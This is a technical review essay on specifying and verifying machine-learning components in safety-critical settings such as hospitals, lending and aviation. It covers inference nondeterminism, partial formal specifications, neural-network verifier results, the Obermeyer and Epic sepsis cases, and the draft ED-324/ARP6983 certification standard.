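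The design originally depended on TVM, a compiler that transforms a network in so many ways that it is hard to trace an instruction back to the model. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues wrote a replacement from scratch. It turns matrices into chip instructions in a few separate steps, and an inspector can examine the output of each. It also plans the work before the program runs, which makes the running time more predictable. An aircraft needs this because a correct answer may be useless if it arrives too late. So far they have run only LeNet-5, the small digit-reading network, and only in simulators.

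Most models run on commercial chips through low-level routines called kernels, each of which performs an operation such as matrix multiplication. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, points out that suppliers rarely write down what a kernel should compute. For example, two kernels sold as "8-bit attention" might keep their running totals in 16 and 32 bits and give noticeably different results, and nobody could say which was wrong. Veit cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues that ran 87,840 models on five kinds of hardware. Outputs matched those from an NVIDIA chip for 99.8 percent of models on an AMD chip but only 85.9 percent on an Apple one.

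Veit proposes a written contract with eight parts: a name, the operations it covers, the conditions on the inputs, the required result, the tolerance, a reference computation, a test procedure, and the pattern that would reveal a violation. Each guarantee has its own contract. A kernel that always returns the same bits but gives wrong results for arrays of an unusual size would meet its contract on repeatability and violate the one on shapes. Each test must also catch at least one faulty kernel that passes ordinary checks, because otherwise passing the test would mean little.

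These contracts are not a formal semantics. Veit intends them for engineers, and a kernel passes by meeting the tolerance on a sample of inputs. Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. In Veit's main example it is 0.5 percent, supposedly derived from the precision of the 8-bit format, but that format's own rounding error can reach 6.25 percent, and Veit shows no calculation connecting the two figures. An assessor would need that calculation to judge whether the tolerance is so loose that faulty kernels pass or so tight that good ones fail.

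A contract needs a trustworthy reference, and *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) provides one for basic arithmetic as a library written in Lean, the proof assistant behind TorchLean. For each certified routine, Lean has checked a proof that the routine returns exactly the specified result for every input, including special values such as infinity. Other theorems relate these results to real arithmetic. For example, rounding to the nearest number in a binary format introduces an error of at most half the gap between neighbouring numbers. More than 102 million comparisons with an independent test suite found no differences.

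FloatLib is up to 116 times as fast as Universal, another software library for unusual number formats, but slower than the widely used MPFR on some tasks. FloatLib's proofs cover arithmetic done in software. A graphics chip does its arithmetic in circuits, so a hospital would still have to test the chip's results against a reference like FloatLib or trust them untested.

### One question, eighty answers

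Small rounding differences can visibly change a language model's output, because each token (a word or part of a word) affects every token after it. At a temperature setting of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

A deployed system often doesn't compute what its specification says. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion weights about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

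A server can give different answers to the same request, mainly because it groups requests from different users into batches, and its kernels split their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The variation was usually attributed to a chip's processors finishing in an unpredictable order and so adding their results in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this isn't the main cause, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical bits. Batch-invariant kernels fix the problem by adding in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

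Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences can affect a model's performance by running four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, both standard deviations were zero. In one case, two answers diverged at a word where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in the first run, but 46.64 and 46.65 percent in the second. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits to save memory but computing in 32. This makes such reversals rare but still possible, and small variations remained on some of their other tests.

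*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) describes a similar experiment on financial work. Five models answered questions about banks' annual reports, wrote summaries for clients and turned questions into database queries, with 16 runs for each condition. At temperature 0, two models with 7 and 8 billion weights gave identical outputs every time. On the questions about annual reports, two larger models gave identical outputs in 75 and 56 percent of runs, and the largest, with 120 billion weights, did so in only 12.5 percent (2 of 16). Database queries were the most stable task and didn't vary even at a slightly higher temperature.

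Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that smaller models are more repeatable and sort models into compliance tiers by size. The evidence for this is weak. They compared five models from different makers, running on different services, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of the software and hardware. Both researchers also work for IBM, which makes one of the two models with perfect scores. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports a counterexample from tests by the developers of SGLang, a popular program for running language models. A model with 8 billion weights gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials when the batches varied, but only one with batch-invariant kernels. A bank should therefore test the whole service it plans to use rather than infer repeatability from a model's size.

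As with training, a repeatable result can still be wrong. When two tokens are almost tied, fixing the order of the sums makes the system choose the same one every time and hides how close the choice was. A hospital that wants to know whether a summary of a patient's notes is fragile would do better to vary the conditions on purpose and compare the results.

### What repeatability costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't use the fastest way of splitting each sum. LMSYS measured an average 34 percent increase in running time with its two best attention kernels, and it recommends the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one user out of eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and total output fell by more than half.

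One alternative is to generate text with the fast kernels and check it afterwards. The program recomputes a block of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, which always gives the same result. If a token differs, the program discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last matching token. In the reported tests, more than half of the requests needed no correction. The extra work falls mostly on requests that need repeatability, so the method would suit a bank that wanted repeatable output for credit decisions but not for marketing emails.

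*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method. Most fast kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun therefore processes each user's question alone, then generates the answers in batches padded to a constant size, which was 256 in the experiments. The output rate was 15 to 324 percent higher than with batch-invariant kernels. However, the padding wastes computation when few people are using the service. With a single active request, CoRun became slower than batch-invariant kernels once the padded size exceeded 64.

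| Measurement | Ordinary | Repeatable | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-weight model | 26 s | 42 to 55 s | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| LMSYS: 256 requests of 1,024 tokens, with one of its attention kernels | 30.9 s | 44.0 s | 1.4 times |
| Gond and colleagues: 11 requests, one of them repeatable | 931 tokens/s | 415 tokens/s | 2.2 times |
| Zhao and colleagues: one generation step for 32 requests, batch-invariant kernels | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms | 4.6 times |
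| Zhao and colleagues: the same step with CoRun | 19.4 ms | 32.6 ms | 1.7 times |

The models and chips differ, so the rows don't show a trend over time.

Zhao and colleagues also give an exact guarantee that the same question with the same random seed gets the same answer, regardless of who else is using the service or when the request arrives. They prove this step by step over the length of an answer. Their test of the running system compared only the first 8 tokens of each answer, while the Feynman answers first differed at token 103. But they also required the probabilities to match exactly, which would expose a rounding difference long before it changed a word.

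The guarantee applies only while the weights, settings, hardware, software and division of work among chips stay the same. An auditor who wants to repeat a decision two years later may no longer have the same chips. *DiFR* (2025) notes that exact comparison of a provider's outputs works if both sides use the same model, program and device, but real services mix several types of chip, so the checker has to accept small differences. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a provider can also replace the model behind an unchanged name. No kernel can protect against that, so a bank would need its own copy of the weights or a contract that fixes the model version.

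These slowdowns come from serving very large models to many users at once. A loan model with a few dozen inputs can score one application at a time on an ordinary processor, in a fixed order, and the bank would hardly notice the difference in speed. The bank could then reasonably aim for bit-for-bit equality with a specification at SL2, as long as it also stops the compiler from fusing or reordering operations.

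## Specifying what a learned component should do

Even if the bank's server returns exactly ⟦G⟧(x) for every applicant x, the bank still needs a specification to judge the scores by.

### The function nobody can write down

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calls a model f correct if

```
f(x) = g(x)   for every possible input x
```

where g is the true function from inputs to right answers. Pai adds that g is usually unknown. This is hardly a coincidence. If the bank could write g down, a programmer could code it, and the bank would have no use for training.

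One exception is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The networks stand in for a large table of advice that engineers had already computed, and they take up less memory than the table. Here g is the table. The ward alarm and the loan model have no such table.

In lending, g is hard to define. Two applicants can fill in identical forms, and then one repays while the other loses a job and defaults. So g can at best be a probability, the share of all such applicants who would default. The bank never sees that share, only one outcome per loan. Hospitals have a further problem, because treatment changes the outcome. If a nurse acts on an early warning and the patient recovers, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

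Developers often pick a column in the data and train the model to predict it, instead of specifying what the model should do. That column then serves as the specification, even if no one has examined it as one. Mohseni and colleagues warn that what the model learns may not match its designers' objectives. The mismatch can also start earlier, when developers choose a column that doesn't reflect those objectives.

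### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and easier appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent automatically became candidates for the programme.

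The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it wasn't miscalculating. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that choosing equally sick patients regardless of race would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

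They then trained three new models on the same inputs and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the patients in the top 3 percent when the target was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer confirmed the problem on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84 percent. Two New York state agencies told the company in writing to stop using the software unless it could show that the software didn't discriminate.

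A complete formal semantics would not have revealed any of this, but plain English might have. If a hospital manager had been required to sign the sentence "patients who will cost more need more care", somebody could have objected to it.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Epic, whose record-keeping software runs in many US hospitals, sells an alarm much like the ward alarm in the running example. It warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. The version hospitals used in 2019 was a logistic regression that scored each patient every 15 minutes. A full formal specification already exists for this kind of model.

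In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught, and only 183 of the septic patients it flagged had not promptly received antibiotics.

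In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on these orders can score well by predicting what doctors have already noticed, which is not why the hospital bought it.

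This case is less clear-cut than the first, although arithmetic errors didn't cause the gap in AUC. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic, and some of the gap may have arisen because a model trained at three other health systems didn't suit Michigan's patients.

### Rules that can be written down

Nobody can write down g, but people know some facts about it, and each fact gives a partial specification. Let f(x) be the predicted risk for case x.

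**Robustness** around a recorded case c requires

```
|f(x) − f(c)| ≤ δ   for every x with |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for each measurement i
```

For the ward alarm, ε might be 2 beats a minute for the pulse and 1 breath a minute for the breathing rate, roughly the measurement error, and δ might be 0.02. A model that gives a dying patient a risk of 1 percent still satisfies the rule if it gives similarly low risks for all nearby readings.

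A hospital can't require that a small change in a patient's readings never alters the decision to page a nurse, whatever the readings are. A long series of small changes can turn a healthy patient's readings into a dying patient's, so if no small change may alter the decision, both patients must get the same one. The hospital can therefore require robust decisions only around particular cases that someone has chosen.

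**Monotonicity** is the form of the bank's debt rule:

```
f(d, rest) ≤ f(d′, rest)   whenever d ≤ d′
```

The toy loan model obeys the debt rule, but so would a model that also penalised everyone in certain postcodes. The rule must also be true. Risk generally rises with breathing rate, but a pulse of 40 and a pulse of 140 can both be dangerous, so requiring risk to rise with pulse would make a hospital's alarm worse.

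**Output limits** fix a range for the answer in some region R of the inputs:

```
a ≤ f(x) ≤ b   for every x in R
```

The hospital could require the model to output a risk of at least 0.3, the threshold for paging, whenever a patient takes more than 30 breaths a minute and has a systolic blood pressure below 90. A model that paged only for these patients would satisfy the rule, but any nurse would already be worried about them.

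**Hard logical constraints** rule out combinations of outputs that can't all be true. A patient who deteriorates within 6 hours has also deteriorated within 12 and within 24, so

```
f₆(x) ≤ f₁₂(x) ≤ f₂₄(x)
```

Models trained on data alone often break such rules. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, trained separate models to predict the risk of diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten, using 18 facts about each participant in a large British health study. For about 20 percent of patients, logistic regression and random forests predicted a lower risk over some longer period than over a shorter one. Neural networks and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, did so for more than 99 percent. The random forests broke the rule least but were the least accurate at five years, so choosing the most accurate model would not have prevented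 these errors.

A program can easily make such outputs consistent without making them more accurate. Suppose the alarm wrongly predicts a risk of 0.30 within 6 hours, then sensible risks of 0.05 within 12 hours and 0.08 within 24. If the program replaces each number with the highest so far, all three become 0.30. This makes the predictions consistent but makes the 12-hour and 24-hour ones worse.

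Giunchiglia and colleagues also describe a set of road videos with 243 rules about what a camera can see, for example that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. Six advanced networks broke at least one rule in at least 89 percent of their predictions, whatever threshold the researchers set for reporting a label. The training data also broke some of the rules. This is a problem for the National Academies' view that the training examples are the specification, because some of the examples here contradict common knowledge.

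A useless model can satisfy all four kinds of rule. If a model gives every patient a risk of 0.5, its score is perfectly robust, never falls as breathing quickens, stays above 0.3 where it should and is consistent over time, but it would page a nurse for every patient. Any ordinary test on past patients would reveal this problem, so the rules belong alongside tests. A proved rule also covers combinations of readings that no past patient had.

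Pai suggests a different kind of requirement, a limit on the model's error rate derived from how often the whole system may fail. This limit does not define the right answer in any particular case.

### From metres and debts to network inputs

The rules above refer to breaths per minute and debts, but a verifier works only on the network's scaled numbers. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) analyses this embedding gap and presents a language for bridging it.

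They divide a program with a learned component into parts. An embedding function e turns a real case into the network's inputs, the network f computes its outputs, and a function u turns these back into something meaningful, such as a speed or a risk. A proof about the whole program then takes three steps:

1. Any component that obeys a certain rule in real-world terms makes the whole program safe.
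2. Any network that obeys a certain rule about scaled numbers also obeys the real-world rule once e and u are attached.
3. The actual network f obeys the rule about scaled numbers.

Proof assistants are good at step 1 and network verifiers at step 3, but neither suits step 2. Verifiers can't reason about arbitrary code in e and u. In a proof assistant, a person would have to write out and work with a rule that may involve tens of thousands of inputs. People usually write the rule three times, once each for training, verification and proof, and trust that the versions agree.

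Daggitt and colleagues' example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. The crosswind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. A network reads the current sensor value s and the previous value r, and changes the car's sideways speed by c. From the equations of motion,

```
next position = (c + 2s − r) − 2 × current sensor error
                + previous sensor error + change in wind
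```

If the part in brackets is always between −1.25 and 1.25, the car is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so it stays on the road. The network therefore must satisfy |c + 2s − r| < 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. That completes step 1, which Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda.

The user writes this rule in Vehicle, in metres, together with the scaling, which turns a reading s into (s + 4)/8. Vehicle then converts the rule into a query for the verifier, which searches for scaled readings a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625 that make c + 16a − 8b at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. If there are none, the network obeys the rule. A road engineer can check the version in metres, but would have trouble relating 5.25 to the road.

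Daggitt and colleagues have proved that this translation is sound. Vehicle can also turn the same rule into a penalty for use in training, which makes the network more likely to satisfy the rule but doesn't guarantee it. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network's file, so the Agda proof stops working if anyone retrains the network without verifying it again. This check would suit a lender that retrains every quarter.

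The bank would soon run into one of Vehicle's limits. Suppose its network receives debts D and income I as separate inputs, and the rule is that a higher ratio of debt to income never lowers the risk. To compare two applicants, the rule needs the condition

```
D₁ / I₁ ≤ D₂ / I₂,   or equivalently   D₁ × I₂ ≤ D₂ × I₁
```

This rule multiplies two unknowns together, and Marabou, the verifier that Vehicle uses, accepts only linear conditions. Vehicle would reject the rule with an error message that gives the reason. The bank could instead state two linear rules, that more debt never lowers the risk and that more income never raises it. But these don't cover a pair in which one applicant owes a little less than the other and earns far less. Giving the network the ratio of debt to income as an input would solve the problem, so it helps to think about the rule before designing the model.

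Specifying "all else equal" can also cause problems. If the network receives both the applicant's debt and monthly repayments, raising the debt while holding the repayments fixed may describe a loan that no bank offers. The verifier could then report a violation that no real applicant could cause.

Vehicle also assumes real-number arithmetic, and Agda has to accept the verifier's answer without checking it. Daggitt and colleagues call their car a toy and say that the method doesn't easily apply to language or images, which lack clear criteria of correctness.

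### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best current evidence comes from the verifiers' annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For each query, a verifier must prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. These are some of the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN:

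| Networks | Weights | Queries | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
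| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled every query about a network with 138 million weights, though some of those queries let only a single pixel vary. It left more than a third of the queries unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Attention in transformers multiplies computed values by one another, which makes good bounds much harder to find. The proposers had already shrunk these transformers to make the task feasible, and the transformers label only about 60 percent of images correctly.

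The networks for aircraft parts are the closest match to the ward alarm. They read several sensors over time, and the properties include robustness, monotonicity and output limits. Seven of the verifiers settled all 62 queries. But most of these queries cover only inputs close to a particular reading, which is easier to check than a rule for all patients. On a separate set of 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks, four verifiers found a counterexample for every query. So for a model with a few dozen inputs, the likelier obstacle is that the rule turns out to be false.

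Training networks to be robust and easier to verify can make them less accurate. One set of networks in the competition had been trained this way. For the larger of two permitted changes to small colour photographs, one of these networks labelled 57 percent of the photographs correctly and was provably stable on only 35 percent. Ordinary networks label more than 95 percent correctly.

Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. That result deserves caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and a false proof here would probably go unnoticed, since the proposers had removed the queries with known counterexamples. Vibecheck, a newcomer with AI-written code, came second and gave no wrong answers.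 The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which a certification body would surely want too.

*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. Most concerned small or medium-sized networks and used narrow benchmarks, with little testing in real use. Only seven explicitly discussed their own limitations. The review's list of applications includes vehicle controllers and 6G networks but not medicine or lending.

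Current methods can prove little about large language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to show that slightly changing the numbers that represent a text would not change the next token produced by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. At one size of change, it succeeded for 20 of 50 samples. These results aren't proofs in the strict sense, because they rely on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. Each result also covers only one token, while a summary of a patient's notes may have several hundred.

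### What can be specified for a language model

A hospital doesn't have to verify a language model to guarantee something about its output. It can put an ordinary program between the model and the user:

```
deliver(x) = f(x)       if allowed(x, f(x))
             fallback   otherwise
```

Whatever f is, the user receives either the fallback, such as a message asking a doctor to write the text, or output that has passed the check. The proof involves only the checking program, so the size of the model does not affect it. Newcomb and Ochoa's review includes such a monitor for chatbots, which checks whether a conversation follows a specified protocol. The monitor needs structured information about what the user has asked for, which a chatbot built on a large language model may not supply.

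Here are three checks the hospital could specify exactly for a system that summarises notes and drafts prescriptions, each with an error that would get through:

| Requirement | What the program checks | An error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Every prescription has a drug from the hospital's list, a number and a unit | The wrong drug, correctly written |
| Permitted actions | The model may read this patient's record and draft an order, but not submit one | A harmful draft that a tired doctor signs |
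| Cited source | Every statement names a note in this patient's record and quotes words that appear in it | "Can take penicillin", with the quotation "penicillin" from a note about an allergy |

The hospital can tighten these rules, for example by setting a maximum dose for each drug or a minimum length for quotations. The last error is harder to rule out, because the program would have to determine whether the note supports the statement, which depends on what both mean.

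The competition's two text filters are an attempt to deal with meaning. One is a small network that screens medical questions before they reach a chatbot. For each question of the kind it should recognise, the proposers generated rewordings, used a language model to convert the question and its rewordings to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The property is that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Across both filters, this was false in 662 of 1,080 cases. Some of those failures may not matter, since a box can contain points that correspond to no sentence. Even where the property is proved, a patient may word the question in a way that falls outside the box.

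No comparable rule exists for a sound diagnosis in free text. The checking program would need a condition that is true only when the text gives the right diagnosis for this patient. To evaluate that condition, the program would have to interpret the text and determine what is wrong with the patient, so it would already be the diagnostic system the hospital wanted.

The hospital can make part of the problem easier by having the system choose a code from a fixed list of diagnoses. It can then set hard rules about the codes, such as never excluding a heart attack while a certain blood test is above its limit. But a code leaves out the reasoning and doubts that a doctor would want to read. The hospital can also measure how often the system was right about past patients whose diagnosis is now known, but even excellent accuracy doesn't define the right answer for the next patient.

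## What aviation certification asks of machine learning

Aviation has come closest to requiring an exact description of a trained model for approval. A draft standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would have developers describe each trained model unambiguously and show that the program on the aircraft preserves the meaning of that description. The draft fills a gap in DO-178C, the existing standard for aircraft software.

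### From a requirement to a line of code

DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). At level A, developers must link every system requirement to more detailed software requirements, source code and tests, and an inspector must be able to follow the links in both directions. Suppose a helicopter has to warn its pilot when fuel falls below 100 kilograms. The inspector can find the line of code that compares the fuel reading with 100, and the tests that try 99, 100 and 101. Code that no requirement calls for counts against the developer even if it works (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). At level C, tests must run every statement, and at levels A and B they must also try each outcome of every decision.

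DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, lets developers replace some of these reviews and tests with proofs. The developer must write whatever the proof is about in a notation with a mathematically defined syntax and semantics, justify the soundness of the method, and list its assumptions. Some tests on the actual computer are still compulsory. Aviation therefore already requires a formal semantics, but only when a developer wants a proof to count toward certification.

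In a trained network, code can't be linked to requirements, because training sets all the weights together and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight implements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two organisations writing the draft, describes the low-level design as produced by the machine and not directly traceable to functional needs. Measuring how much of the code tests exercise doesn't help either. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that a single test can reach 100 percent coverage of a neural network, since every input passes through all its neurons.

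Zietsman attributes the break partly to non-determinism, but a network with fixed weights can always give the same output for the same input and still have no traceable design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explains the difficulty better in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, where it concedes that the behaviour of a learned component may be hard to describe fully through requirements passed down from the system.

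### The draft standard

EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee's draft groups one or more models and the programs that prepare their inputs and outputs into a single unit called a machine learning constituent.

Engineers often draw software development as a V, working down from requirements to code and then back up through tests to the complete system. The draft joins two Vs into a W, one for design and one for implementation. In the design V, developers write requirements for the constituent, set quality criteria for the data, divide the data into training, validation and test sets, train the model and check it against the requirements. In the implementation V, they turn the trained model into software or hardware under the existing standards and check the result.

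The model description connects the two Vs. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, the description must unambiguously define the function of every operator and the rules for combining them. It leaves out matters that concern only training, such as the loss function. The deployed program must preserve the meaning that the description defines. If it does, developers don't have to repeat on the aircraft's computer all the checks they made after training. Gauffriau and colleagues call this preservation the draft's main objective for implementation.

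The committee deliberately prescribes no notation or tool, so applicants have to decide how exact a description must be to count as "unambiguous". An applicant might give only formulas over the real numbers (SL0) or also specify the order of every operation (SL2). A formal semantics would meet the objective, but the draft doesn't clearly require one.

### Requirements for a helicopter's weight

In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) worked through the implementation V for one of the helicopter neural networks whose rounding errors they had studied earlier. Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight, so the network estimates it at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times. Valot and colleagues assumed the network would need approval at level C.

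Nobody has a formula that gives the right weight for every input, so they wrote requirements like these instead:

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, as a share of the maximum takeoff weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the model explains | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Bounds on these two measures for all flights, with 99% confidence | Below 3.15%; above 76% | Below 2%; above 82.8% |
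| Change in output when every input moves by the smallest possible step | Below 0.001 | Met with 16-bit integers and 32-bit floating point |
| Intermediate results | Always within the specified range | Shown with interval bounds |
| Output of the deployed program | Same bits as the trained model | Met in 8 of 9 configurations |

The failed configuration used fused steps, and turning them off fixed the problem. Only the requirement on intermediate results relies on proof. Valot and colleagues checked the matching bits on 2,110 test samples, and the 99 percent confidence depends on future flights resembling those samples.

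To keep intermediate results in range, they replaced the network's original operators, which could produce arbitrarily large numbers, with operators that cut values off at 0 and 1. This changes the function the network computes, and they note that the model might need more training to recover its accuracy. They then wrote the algorithm in SCADE, a formal modelling tool whose code generator is already approved for aircraft software. People compared the SCADE version with the ONNX file by reading both, so the argument still relies partly on human inspection.

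Because the weights are in a separate data file, Valot and colleagues can retrain the model without changing the program, as long as a measure of the weights' size stays below its value before training. The program has to be safe for any weights within that limit. A bank that retrains its loan model every quarter could use the same arrangement to avoid recertifying its code each time.

### Status and disputes

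EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, lists ED-324 as a draft due for publication on 31 December 2026. The date has slipped. An earlier version of the page gave the end of 2025, and the presentation from August 2025 gave June 2026. At the time of the presentation, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow in June 2027.

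The first edition will cover only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, where a failure can kill people.

They also describe a disagreement about what evidence should count. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft focuses on the development process rather than the deployed component. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics, including expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and completeness of the data, and then show that the deployed system meets them. Under this approach, an exact model description would be useful evidence but wouldn't need to be compulsory.

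The FAA has already agreed on a method of compliance for a neural network without ED-324. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends cruising altitudes, in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The function is rated level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins submitted its network design, training data and process, operating conditions and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy its existing rules. An authority can therefore handle a low-risk model case by case, but this example provides little evidence about whether that approach would work for a model that could cause a serious accident.

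EASA has put more effort into general guidance. Its 283-page concept paper from 2024 sets objectives for data, training and implementation, some of which correspond to the draft's requirements for an exact description and preserved meaning. Until the rules are finished, EASA uses these objectives in case-by-case approvals. In June 2026 it proposed a new issue of the paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. It accepted comments until 12 August.

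EASA published a separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It would create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA would like ED-324 to support this rulemaking, so it is concerned about the delays.

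In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report the FAA issued in June, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. It also assesses run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a learned component and switches control to a simpler backup when necessary. The work behind the report ended in September 2024.

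Paul, Prince and colleagues, mostly from GE, prepared another report for the FAA based on three "overarching properties". The developer must define the intended behaviour correctly and completely, the product must follow that definition, and anything in the product beyond the definition must do no unacceptable harm. The last property could replace DO-178C's rule against code without a requirement, a rule that is unworkable for a model's individual weights. Assessors would still need a way to tell whether a definition is complete.

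### When is a specification complete?

Zietsman argues that neither ED-324 nor EASA's proposal answers this question for the written instructions that govern an AI system, such as a language model's system prompt. Under DO-178C, a set of requirements is complete when every requirement can be traced to evidence and every piece of code can be traced back to a requirement. Zietsman wants comparable tests for the instructions, which should state what success means, how people will check it, and when the instructions stop being valid.

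The evidence for this proposal is thin. Zietsman designed a framework and scored 34 such documents with it. None stated when it would expire, but Zietsman acknowledges that finding a gap with one's own framework is circular. The criticism also concerns instructions to AI systems, while ED-324 deals mainly with trained models that have no such instructions.

A similar problem does arise for trained models, though. A helicopter model that was wrong by 15 percent of the maximum weight on one takeoff in a hundred, and by 1.5 percent on the others, would have a mean error of about 1.6 percent, well within the 3 percent limit. Engineers could add a limit on the largest error, then another for takeoffs in strong wind, but they would have no rule for when to stop. They can complete the model description by listing every operator and weight, but they have no comparable way to complete the statement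 of what the model should do unless someone already knows all the right answers.

### A table around the network

For aircraft collision avoidance, engineers do have a table of right answers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use it to correct the network's mistakes. They train a network to imitate the table, compare the two at every point in the table, and store each point where the network is wrong. When the system runs, it looks in this list of errors first:

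```
advice(x) = stored answer   if x is in the list of errors
            f(x)            otherwise
```

The combination agrees with the table at every listed point, however bad the network is. A worse network only makes the list longer. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested on the same data. This is legitimate here because the network only has to reproduce a known table, but it would normally be a serious mistake, since a network usually has to generalise to new cases.

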